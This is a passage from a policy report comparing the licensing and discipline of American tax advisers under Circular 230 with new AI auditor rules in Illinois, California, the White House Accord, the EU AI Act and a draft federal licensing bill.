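# Licensing AI auditors on the model of tax advisers, and where the comparison fails

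## How tax work is divided among licensed professions

An AI auditor is an outside person or organisation that checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or its developer, against stated criteria and reports the result. In 2026 American lawmakers began to regulate this work. Illinois required audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models, California created a registry of AI auditors, and members of Congress drafted a proposal for a federal licence. Lawmakers now face practical questions about who may audit an AI company, what that person must know and who can stop a bad auditor from working.

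The United States has no single license for tax advisers. States license attorneys and certified public accountants (CPAs), while the federal government licenses enrolled agents, who specialize in tax. Members of all three professions may represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, and all must follow the same federal conduct rules, known as Circular 230.

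### Gatekeepers

Governments regulate such professionals partly to protect their clients and partly because a professional can refuse to help a client break the law. Legal scholars use the term "gatekeeper" for a private professional whose cooperation a client needs and who can block misconduct by withholding it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct that others commit and profit from. The paper's examples include the accountants and lawyers of fraudulent clients, and it uses "gatekeeper liability" to mean the liability of private parties "able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers".

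Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, reviews the usual explanation for why a professional would turn away a paying client. A gatekeeper works for many clients and depends on a reputation for honesty, so helping one client cheat earns one fee but risks the income from all the others. The incentive to refuse is strongest where the law requires clients to get the gatekeeper's approval. It weakens where one client pays a large share of the fees, or where outsiders cannot tell that the gatekeeper has failed. Langenbucher also notes that scholars have never agreed on who counts as a gatekeeper. They have applied the word to investment banks, credit rating agencies and even independent company directors, but the standard case is the financial auditor.

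A tax practitioner fits the definition only in part. A company that must publish audited accounts needs an auditor's signature, but a taxpayer may deal with the IRS directly, and a corporation may send an officer or a full-time employee. If a practitioner refuses to sign a doubtful return, the client loses skilled help but can still file the return. Refusal matters more when the client wants something that only a professional can supply, such as a written opinion that may protect against penalties if the IRS later rejects the client's position.

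### Four kinds of credential

"Licensed", "registered", "certified" and "accredited" often pass for synonyms, and professional titles add to the confusion. The words here have fixed meanings.

A licence is state permission that a person or firm must have to do a kind of work lawfully. One example is enrolment as an agent, which a tax specialist who is neither an attorney nor a CPA needs in order to represent paying clients across the full range of federal tax matters. The U.S. Code refers to enrolled agents "properly licensed to practice".

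Registration means being entered on an official list, with or without a test of competence. Anyone who prepares all or substantially all of a federal tax return for pay must have a preparer tax identification number. The IRS cites section 6109 of the tax code and 2010 regulations as the basis for this requirement. It uses the number to identify who prepared a return. The number is not evidence of skill, and some people prepare returns for pay with no other credential.

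Certification is a recognised body's statement that a person has shown a given competence, and it is not by itself a legal requirement for working. Britain's Chartered Institute of Taxation and Association of Taxation Technicians require tax knowledge and experience from their members. Watkins and Aston (2025), in *Regulation of the tax advisory market*, a study for the campaign group TaxWatch, found that these were the only two tax-specific bodies among the seven that enforce the profession's shared code of conduct. Advisers did not have to join either one. The American title "certified public accountant" is misleading because a CPA holds a state licence. Enrolled agents are not allowed to call themselves "certified".

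Accreditation is an official body's finding that an organisation is competent and impartial enough to assess others. The nearest tax example is the approval of course providers. Enrolled agents must take courses to keep their status, and the courses count only if the provider is an accredited educational institution or is recognised by a state licensing body, the IRS, or an organisation that the IRS has accepted for this purpose. The provider must teach current material, use instructors who know the subject, and keep completion records for four years. Such a provider fits the definition only loosely, because it mostly teaches and only sometimes tests, but it is an officially approved organisation that vouches for individuals.

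### Germany and the United Kingdom

A government that creates a credential must also decide how much work to reserve for its holders. Germany's statute on tax advice, the Steuerberatungsgesetz, makes nearly all professional help in tax matters reserved work, which only holders of named credentials may legally perform. The main groups are tax advisers (*Steuerberater*), attorneys and public auditors. Anyone else who gives tax advice as a business breaks the law, even if the advice is sound. A tax adviser must ordinarily pass a state examination and must belong to a professional chamber, which supervises its members.

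Mulligan, Bassey and colleagues (2022) compared five countries for the European Parliament in *Regulation of intermediaries, including tax advisers, in the EU/Member States*. They found that Germany legally protects the status of tax adviser, while Italy, Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom do not. German law also reserves the work itself, so outsiders can neither use the title nor do the job. Watkins and Aston, who favour stricter regulation in Britain, credit the German model with high standards but accept that it may restrict access to the market.

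By contrast, anyone in the United Kingdom could set up as a tax adviser, whatever they knew about tax, until registration arrived in 2026. Watkins and Aston put the market at about 85,000 firms serving 12 million taxpayers. Research for the British tax authority estimated that 68% of tax agents belonged to a professional body. The share was just over half among agents with a turnover below £60,000 and 86% among those at or above it, so larger practices were more likely to be subject to professional discipline. The worst sanction was expulsion, and expelled members could go on advising.

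The United States falls between the two. Anyone who registers can usually prepare tax returns for pay, but representing a taxpayer before the IRS generally requires a licence. State law reserves legal advice and the signing of financial audits to particular professions.

### The legal basis of the American division

Two federal statutes govern who may represent a taxpayer. One of them, section 330 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, descends from an act of 1884 and lets the Secretary of the Treasury regulate people who represent others before the department. The Secretary may require representatives to show, before they are admitted, that they have good character, a good reputation, the necessary qualifications and the competence to help people present their cases.

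That power is subject to section 500 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Administrative practice; general provisions*. An attorney in good standing with a state bar may represent a client before federal agencies generally, except in patent matters, and a qualified CPA may do so before the IRS. Each need only file a written declaration that they are currently qualified and are authorized to act for the particular client. Congress passed the provision in 1965 and, according to Lubbers in *Agency Practice Act*, meant it to stop agencies from setting their own admission requirements for licensed attorneys.

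Under the two statutes, the Treasury can examine a prospective enrolled agent on tax law in detail, yet it must admit a state-licensed attorney who has never studied the subject. But Section 500 does not limit an agency's power to discipline the people who appear before it, so federal control over attorneys and CPAs begins after they have entered practice.

The detailed rules are in the Treasury Department's *Regulations Governing Practice before the Internal Revenue Service* (2014), known as Circular 230, a name that dates from 1921 according to the IRS (2015). They define "practice" so broadly that a practitioner can come under them without ever meeting an IRS official. Practice includes preparing and filing documents, corresponding with the IRS, representing a client at meetings and hearings, and giving written advice on arrangements with a potential for tax avoidance.

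The 2014 text also describes another class, "registered tax return preparers", who would have to show competence before preparing returns for pay. A federal appeals court ruled against that scheme in 2014, and a Treasury proposal in the Federal Register (2024) would delete the provisions.

### How the three professions qualify

Attorneys are licensed by the states, and each state's highest court controls admission. Candidates normally need a law degree, a pass in the bar examination and a finding of good character. Only licensed attorneys may practise law, which includes giving legal advice, and Circular 230 does not authorise anyone else to do so. For instance, an enrolled agent may argue before the IRS about how the tax rules apply to a client's trust, but may not draft the trust.

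CPAs also qualify through the states. Pennsylvania, according to an older IRS memorandum, follows the usual pattern of requiring good moral character, a set level of education, a pass in the CPA examination and a period of experience. The law reserves the audit of financial statements for CPAs, who sign to show investors and lenders that an outsider has checked the accounts, though the boundary varies a little by state. New Jersey has a separate class of licensed "public accountants" who may perform any service that the law assigns to CPAs, so the IRS treated them as eligible to practise before it (IRS, 2010).

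Of the three groups, only enrolled agents have to pass a federal test of tax knowledge to qualify. An applicant must be at least 18, hold a preparer number and pass a written examination. The IRS may also check whether the applicant has filed all required returns, has paid or arranged to pay any tax due, and has done anything that would justify suspending a practitioner.

The IRS's *Enrolled Agent Special Enrollment Examination User Fee Update* (2026) describes a three-part examination that candidates generally have three years to pass. A contractor develops and runs the test under IRS supervision. The topics are based partly on surveys of working enrolled agents, outside tax experts help to write the questions, and the IRS sets the pass mark by analysing a test population's scores. The examination closes each March and April to be updated for changes in the law. From May 2026 each part costs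 $66 in government fees and $251 in contractor's fees, so a candidate who passes every part at the first attempt pays $951. There were 75,304 enrolled agents on 31 January 2026.

Former IRS employees can also enrol without taking the examination if they spent five continuous years applying and interpreting the tax code and apply within three years of leaving the agency. The IRS may limit their enrolment to their specialty. Enrolment is open to individuals but not to firms.

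An enrolled agent must renew every three years and complete 72 hours of continuing education in each cycle, including six on ethics. At least 16 hours must be completed each year. An agent who does not meet these requirements moves to an inactive roster and may not practise. After three years on that roster without renewing, the agent loses the status and must qualify again.

Enrolled agents may represent clients before the IRS on the same terms as attorneys and CPAs, but no work is reserved for them alone. By contrast, only attorneys may practise law and only CPAs may perform financial audits. American law can also license people for a small, defined part of a field. Under Circular 230, enrolled actuaries may represent clients only on a list of mostly pension-related provisions, and enrolled retirement plan agents only on certain retirement plan programmes and forms.

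### The duties in Circular 230

A practitioner's central duty is diligence, which means taking due care in preparing and filing documents and in making sure that statements to the Treasury and to clients are correct. Practitioners may rely on another person's work, and are presumed diligent if they used reasonable care in engaging, supervising, training and evaluating that person. The IRS has begun to apply this duty to software. *IRS rolls out AI guidelines for tax pros* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that the agency issued preliminary guidelines in June 2026 that call on firms to exercise due diligence over what AI tools produce.

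A tax practitioner's duty of diligence generally allows them to accept a client's information in good faith without checking it. If the information looks wrong or incomplete, or conflicts with another important fact, the practitioner must make reasonable inquiries. A practitioner who discovers an error in a client's return must tell the client about it. A financial auditor could not accept a client's figures unchecked, because an auditor's job is to test them against evidence.

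The Treasury Department sets minimum standards for positions on tax returns, meaning the legal claims a taxpayer makes about what is taxable or deductible. A practitioner may not wilfully, recklessly or through gross incompetence sign a return containing a position that lacks a reasonable basis, or advise a client to take such a position. The same prohibition covers positions that the tax code defines as "unreasonable". Under that definition, a position that the taxpayer does not disclose to the IRS ordinarily needs substantial authority, which is a stricter test than reasonable basis. Positions in other papers submitted to the IRS face a lower standard and need only be more than frivolous. The practitioner must also warn the client of penalties that are reasonably likely to apply and explain how disclosure might avoid them.

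Circular 230 sets further conditions for written advice. Advisers must base it on reasonable assumptions and consider the facts they know or should know. When they evaluate a tax position, they may not take into account the chance that the IRS will never audit the return.

The rules on conflicts of interest mainly protect clients from divided loyalty. A conflict exists if one client's interests are directly adverse to another's, or if there is a significant risk that the practitioner's own interests or duties to someone else will materially limit the work. The practitioner may still act if they reasonably believe that competent and diligent service is possible, no law forbids it, and every affected client gives informed consent in writing. Separate provisions bar former officials who took a personal and substantial part in a particular government matter from ever representing a party to it.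 Former officials who only had official responsibility for the matter in their last year of service must wait two years.

Circular 230 also regulates competence and fees. The competence required depends on the matter, and a practitioner who lacks it may acquire it by studying the law or consulting an expert. The 2014 version bans most contingent fees, which depend on the result, but a federal court later that year stopped the IRS from applying the ban to ordinary refund claims. The Tax Adviser's *IRS proposes new rules for tax professionals* describes a proposal to classify certain contingent fees as disreputable conduct.

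### Sanctions and who imposes them

The Treasury may censure (publicly reprimand) practitioners, or suspend or disbar them from practice before the IRS. It may also fine them, either in addition or instead, up to the gross income from the misconduct. If a practitioner was acting for a firm that knew or should have known of the conduct, the Treasury may fine the firm too. Grounds for sanction include tax crimes, knowingly giving the Treasury false information, and wilful failure to file one's own tax return.

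Most breaches of the rules lead to a sanction only if they are wilful, but recklessness or gross incompetence is enough for breaches of the standards on return positions, competence, firm procedures and written advice. An administrative law judge hears contested cases, and the losing side may appeal to the Secretary of the Treasury. The Treasury Department requires clear and convincing evidence for disbarment, a fine or a suspension of six months or more, and only a preponderance of the evidence, the lower civil standard, for milder sanctions. A disbarred practitioner may apply for reinstatement after five years.

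The IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility has exclusive charge of this discipline and publishes the results. The IRS bulletin of February 2026, for example, announced sanctions against attorneys, CPAs and enrolled agents. Cohn (2026), in *IRS creates Tax Professional Management Office*, reported that a new body would oversee the office from 28 June 2026, together with the Return Preparer Office, which supervises the enrolled agent examination. Bramwell (2026), in *IRS Sets Up New Tax Professional Management Office*, described the change as integrating both offices into the new one.

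Attorneys and CPAs also answer to the states that license them, and a penalty from one authority can lead to a penalty from the other. Suspension or disbarment by a state counts as disreputable conduct under Circular 230. If a state suspends or revokes a licence for cause, the IRS can use an expedited procedure to suspend the practitioner from practice before it. The practitioner has 30 days to respond, and a full hearing takes place only after the suspension, if the practitioner demands one. The IRS can also notify the state when it sanctions a practitioner. But it cannot take away a law or accountancy licence, so a CPA disbarred from practice before the IRS may still be able to sign financial audits. An enrolled agent's credential grants only the right to practise before the IRS, so disbarment removes everything it allows the agent to do.

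| | Attorney | CPA | Enrolled agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Admission** | State licence: normally a law degree, bar examination and character review | State licence: typically education, CPA examination, experience and good character | Federal licence: three-part tax examination or qualifying IRS service, with checks on tax compliance and conduct |
| **Rights** | Represents taxpayers before the IRS; sole right to practise law | Represents taxpayers before the IRS; signs financial audits, a right that some states extend to other licensed accountants | Represents taxpayers before the IRS; no reserved work of its own |
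| **Duties** | Circular 230 and the state's rules for lawyers | Circular 230 and the state's rules for accountants | Circular 230, including 72 hours of continuing education every three years |
| **Disciplinary body** | State court or bar authority for the licence; IRS Office of Professional Responsibility for tax practice | State accountancy board for the licence; IRS Office of Professional Responsibility for tax practice | IRS Office of Professional Responsibility |

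## Who may audit or oversee an AI system under current rules

Attorneys, CPAs and enrolled agents each answer to an authority that admitted them and can remove them. Few AI auditors will answer to anyone comparable. Illinois requires large AI developers to hire an auditor of their choice. California will keep a register of auditors but will not examine them. It requires audits of companion chatbots but not of frontier developers. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. The European Union (EU) officially approves the organisations that assess certain AI systems. Most of these rules have not yet been put into practice. None of the state audit duties has started, although New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since 2023.

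### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The Act covers frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Large frontier developers are those that train such models and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. The audit duty applies only to them, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets the definition, whichever is later.

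The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example because a model helped someone to build a biological weapon. Section 10 also requires a report on each new model and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections, although *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering the Act's obligations in general. Much of the auditor's work will therefore be checking whether a company follows a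 plan that it wrote itself, and the Act does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe.

Under the Act, an auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. This wording suits a firm better than a lone expert because it concerns the auditor's record of hiring specialists. The Act does not mention a degree, an examination or a minimum number of years in practice. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first part of that phrase for the rules on auditing financial statements, and the Act does not explain how such rules would apply to an AI company's safety procedures.

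The independence conditions bar the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer pays the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. A former employee of the developer may audit it without a waiting period, and the same firm may do the audit year after year.

The developer decides whether an auditor meets these conditions, and no state agency has to approve the choice. From 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which will publish a list of those that have filed. The Act does not create a similar list of auditors.

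The state could still challenge a developer's choice of auditor afterwards. The Attorney General can sue a large developer that fails to get the required audit, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The competence and independence conditions are in the same subsection as the audit duty, so the Attorney General could argue that an audit by an unqualified firm does not count. But the developer would pay that penalty. The Act sets none for the auditor and gives no official the power to stop a careless auditor from taking more clients.

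### The Illinois audit report

The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. To protect secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10. If there are material deviations, the auditor must describe and explain them and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff with enough power in charge of them. To help readers judge the audit itself, the report must name the people who took part and describe the method, the nature of the information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest and the procedures for managing them.

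The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results, so one identifiable person takes responsibility for it. A tax practitioner takes similar responsibility by signing a return, but can be suspended for signing recklessly. An Illinois lead auditor holds no credential under the Act that could be suspended.

The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions itself and may remove what it needs to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and give the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier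 model and five years after.

It is unclear whether state officials can insist on reading the full report. They may ask for access, but the Act lets the developer apply the same redactions to the copy it shows them. The law firm DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see an unredacted copy. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to hold some. This affects the quality of auditing as well as the supervision of developers, because an official who sees only a redacted report will struggle to tell whether the auditor missed something.

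Federal rules could eventually replace the Illinois audit. The Act requires the agency to designate federal laws or guidance whose requirements, including independent audits, are at least substantially equivalent to its own. Developers may then comply with those instead. Congress has not passed such a law, though DLA Piper notes a discussion draft under which the federal government would license auditors.

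### California's register of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors into law. AB 1405 controls who may sell certain AI audits. SB 813 sets up a way for the state to recognise some auditors as experts. The state's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, will run both schemes.

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the agency, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. An audit that a company orders only to reassure its investors seems to fall outside the definition.

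Registration mostly requires disclosure. An auditor pays an annual fee and gives its name, contact details, a short description of its services, any certifications or accreditations it holds and the California laws under which it conducts audits. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate or reliable. The law requires no examination or particular qualification, and does not tell the agency to test an applicant's competence. The agency will publish the information beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. In this respect, registering is similar to obtaining the identification number for paid tax preparers.

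Registered auditors do take on duties, and these are more detailed than the ones in Illinois:

- They may not audit systems or processes that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- They may not assign someone to an audit who worked for the client in the previous 12 months with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- A person working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the client until it is over.
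- The people on an audit must together have the knowledge and skills to do it competently.
- The auditor must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least 10 years.

The auditor initially decides whether a team is competent. But the agency may adopt further professional standards, including for competence, so it could make the requirements stricter without new legislation.

The auditor gives its report to the client and signs a statement that the audit followed the law. The report must describe the results and the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state, so often only the client will learn of those gaps.

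California, unlike Illinois, has a way to remove an auditor. Anyone may report misconduct through the agency's website, and the law protects an auditor's employees from retaliation for doing so. The agency may investigate, and for any violation of the law it may remove the auditor from the register and refer it to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem or contest the decision. An auditor that loses its registration can no longer lawfully sell covered audits in California, although licensed accountants follow a separate route through their own board.

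### Independent verification organisations

SB 813 creates a second status, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is generally an outside body that a government licenses or designates to judge the safety of AI systems or developers. In California, it will be an auditor that the agency has designated as having demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. This designation is close to accreditation.

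The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to set the requirements. Applicants must submit evidence of competence and describe the tests and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether they have staff with enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from those companies if the payment does not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to advise on the criteria.

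By the same date the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Those procedures must take account of six kinds of failure:

- departures from appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on an IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
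- lapses in cybersecurity

Several descriptions of SB 813 fit earlier versions better than the law that passed. An analysis by the California Assembly covers a version that would have put a new California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission in charge. That version also distinguished audits of compliance with state law from assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The enacted law has neither the commission nor the advanced standard.

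Legislators also removed the main incentive to use an IVO. One early version treated a designated body's certification of a model as a defence to liability, and a later one treated it as grounds for presuming that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final text, an audit that followed a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

Designation therefore gives an auditor recognition but no exclusive right to any work. A registered auditor can perform a covered audit without being designated, and no company has to hire an IVO. An auditor that lost its designation could apparently keep auditing as long as it stayed on the AB 1405 register. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has also told officials to study whether an IVO scheme would work there.

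### Whether California requires any audits

SB 813 states that it does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating an AI system. AB 1405 regulates the people who sell audits but does not require anyone to buy one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks but not to undergo audits.

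California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, regulates companion chatbots used by children. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, a day after the two auditor laws. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it. Its main safety duties, which begin on 1 July 2027, include assessing risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot and, by default, limiting a child's use to two hours a day.

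SB 1119 requires operators to undergo independent audits of their compliance. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) defines a child safety audit in almost the same words that AB 1405 uses for a covered AI audit. It therefore appears that from 2029 only registered auditors will be able to do these audits, which some companies are legally required to buy.

The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury and risks prosecution for knowingly certifying something false. Illinois law requires a signature, but not under penalty of perjury. But the public will learn less in California. The official digest published by CalMatters (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill would have required auditors to send every report to the Attorney General, who would have published an annual account of them. Under the final version, the Attorney General may obtain a report from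 the operator only for cause and must keep it confidential. A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent acting for that child, may sue the operator. Illinois gives private individuals no such right.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reported in September that six companies had signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that at the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

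The White House Accord on Super Intelligence originally had no deadlines, but the White House published dates in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By the same day, they are to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work.

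The December commitments do not set qualifications for the auditor, define independence, name an audit standard or require a public body to approve the choice. Each company will hire the auditor it wants, and because the commitments are voluntary, the administration could not use them to force a company to replace its auditor. Any check is likely to come from inside the company. *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, an explainer from the accounting firm EY (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026), discusses how boards could oversee AI more actively.

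Some people who hope to do this work have complained about the lack of rules. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, calls it a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that a credible market would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have a commercial interest in rules that their own firms could meet. But the published commitments support their complaint, because a company could meet the December deadline by hiring almost any outside firm.

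### Notified bodies in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to the tax-adviser model, because public authorities decide who may assess certain AI systems. It gives this work to notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has approved to check products against legal requirements before they go on sale. They are called "notified" because the member state finishes the process by notifying the European Commission of the approval.

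Under Article 31, a notified body must be a legal entity with enough administrative, technical, legal and scientific staff who know the relevant kinds of AI system. It must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of that company's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It may not help design or market the systems it assesses, or offer consultancy that would compromise its judgment. It must also carry liability insurance, unless the member state accepts liability or does the assessment itself.

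Each member state has a notifying authority that checks applicants. An applicant usually proves its competence with a certificate from the national accreditation body, though it may submit other documents instead. The Commission and the other member states then have two weeks to object, or two months if the applicant has no certificate. If a notified body stops meeting the requirements or fails in its duties, the notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw its status, depending on how serious the failure is. The Commission can also investigate, and can withdraw the status itself if the member state refuses to act.

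A notified body is a full gatekeeper where its approval is compulsory, because a company cannot lawfully sell the system without its certificate. But the AI Act requires that approval in few cases. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, in fields such as employment, education and law enforcement, the Act lets the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) assess its own compliance. A company that makes software for sorting job applications therefore needs no outside assessor. The main exception is biometrics, such as identifying people by their faces, where the provider must use a notified body unless it has fully applied technical standards or specifications that the EU recognises. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing approval system for those products, which often involves a notified body too.

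Notified bodies do not approve the kind of general-purpose models the Illinois law covers. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf.

The rules for approving notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to follow in August 2026 and August 2027, but the EU postponed them in 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

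### Human overseers

An auditor examines a system or company from outside for a limited time. The AI Act also regulates human overseers, whom an organisation assigns to watch an AI system in use and intervene when necessary. They usually work for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a hospital that uses diagnostic software.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

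Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Authority is an unusual job qualification because an examination cannot test it. A clerk who understands a loan-scoring system still cannot oversee it effectively if the manager punishes every decision to override it. Only the deployer can grant that authority, and it also judges whether the person is competent and well enough trained. The Act does not require a licence, a certificate or entry on a register.

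The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

Both articles apply from the same postponed dates as the other requirements for high-risk systems. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. The fine falls on the deployer as an organisation. Overseers may lose their jobs for approving bad decisions, but they have no professional status that could be withdrawn, so another deployer could appoint them immediately.

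## The case for a state licence for AI auditors

Illinois requires audits but leaves the developer to judge who is competent to do them. Supporters of a licence think this invites weak audits. A developer that wants only a signed audit can look for the least demanding firm, and a careful firm that takes longer and charges more may lose the job to it. Under a licensing system, a public authority would check auditors before they started work. It could also revoke their licences, which would give them a reason not to be careless or too friendly to a client.

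*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist". No board admits or disciplines AI auditors, and none of the obvious candidates is quite ready. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written framework, but they have not yet built expertise in frontier models into their audit methods. Specialist evaluation labs have that expertise, but they test models and do not certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers they would examine. The column overstates the law by treating those relationships as forbidden in Illinois. The Act bars financial interests, and an unpaid research partnership might not count as one.

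The lack of a credential may also have made audit laws harder to pass. It was part of the reason the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups opposed AB 1405, the state's bill on registering auditors. They wanted auditors to hold a certification confirming their expertise and to face legal consequences for misconduct, and they described the existing field as "virtually non-existent". A California Assembly committee analysis from July 2026 inferred that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them. Legislators had dropped audit requirements from the state's 2025 laws on frontier developers and companion chatbots before passing them. The trade groups represent companies that would have to pay for audits, so they may have had other reasons to object, but a credible licence would answer their objection about credentials.

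### The argument from earlier professions

Malackowski and Malackowski place AI auditing in a longer history of assurance, meaning independent checks that outsiders can rely on. Their first example is Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894. It independently tested electrical equipment, which was setting buildings on fire while manufacturers insisted it was safe. Their second, older example is the Chicago Board of Trade. Grain used to reach Chicago in wagonloads of varying quality, and each buyer had to inspect it. The Board defined standard grades and inspected grain against them, so that a receipt meant the same thing to every trader.

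The last example is the federal securities legislation of 1933 and 1934, which followed the stock market crash. In the column's account, Congress decided who was qualified to examine companies rather than trying to decide which ones were sound. The two writers conclude that a way of measuring a new technology comes first, then a profession that does the measuring, and finally a market that trusts the results. They think it is time for AI to have such a profession, with its own methods, independence standards, peer review and means of holding members to account.

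These examples support creating an assurance profession better than they support a state licence. Insurers and traders, not legislators, built the first two institutions. The column leaves open whether standards for AI should come from a state, the federal government, professional bodies or the market. The securities laws are the closest precedent, but by 1933 the states had been licensing CPAs for decades, beginning with New York in 1896. Congress could assign audits to accountants the states had already examined, but no such group exists for frontier AI. All three examples succeeded, so they cannot show how often such efforts fail.

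The writers, James and Chase Malackowski, have a business interest in the outcome. They co-founded AIQA Global, an AI governance and assurance company, where James is chairman and Chase is chief technology officer. James also works for the consulting firm J.S. Held.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed licensing proposal. They released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 to collect comments before introducing a bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

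The draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small body in the Department of Commerce, the licensing authority. It would have given the centre a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the centre's current budget at $15 million. The centre could also have charged fees to IVOs and large developers, and paid technical experts more than the normal federal scale allows. It would have needed such experts to judge auditors' methods.

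The centre would then have set qualifications, conflict-of-interest rules and standards of practice for IVOs, and licensed the organisations that met them. Every developer with annual revenue above $500 million would have had to hire a licensed IVO within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The IVO would have judged whether the developer had complied with the law's transparency rules, including the duty to follow its own safety framework, and whether that framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An Illinois auditor does not have to make the second judgement.

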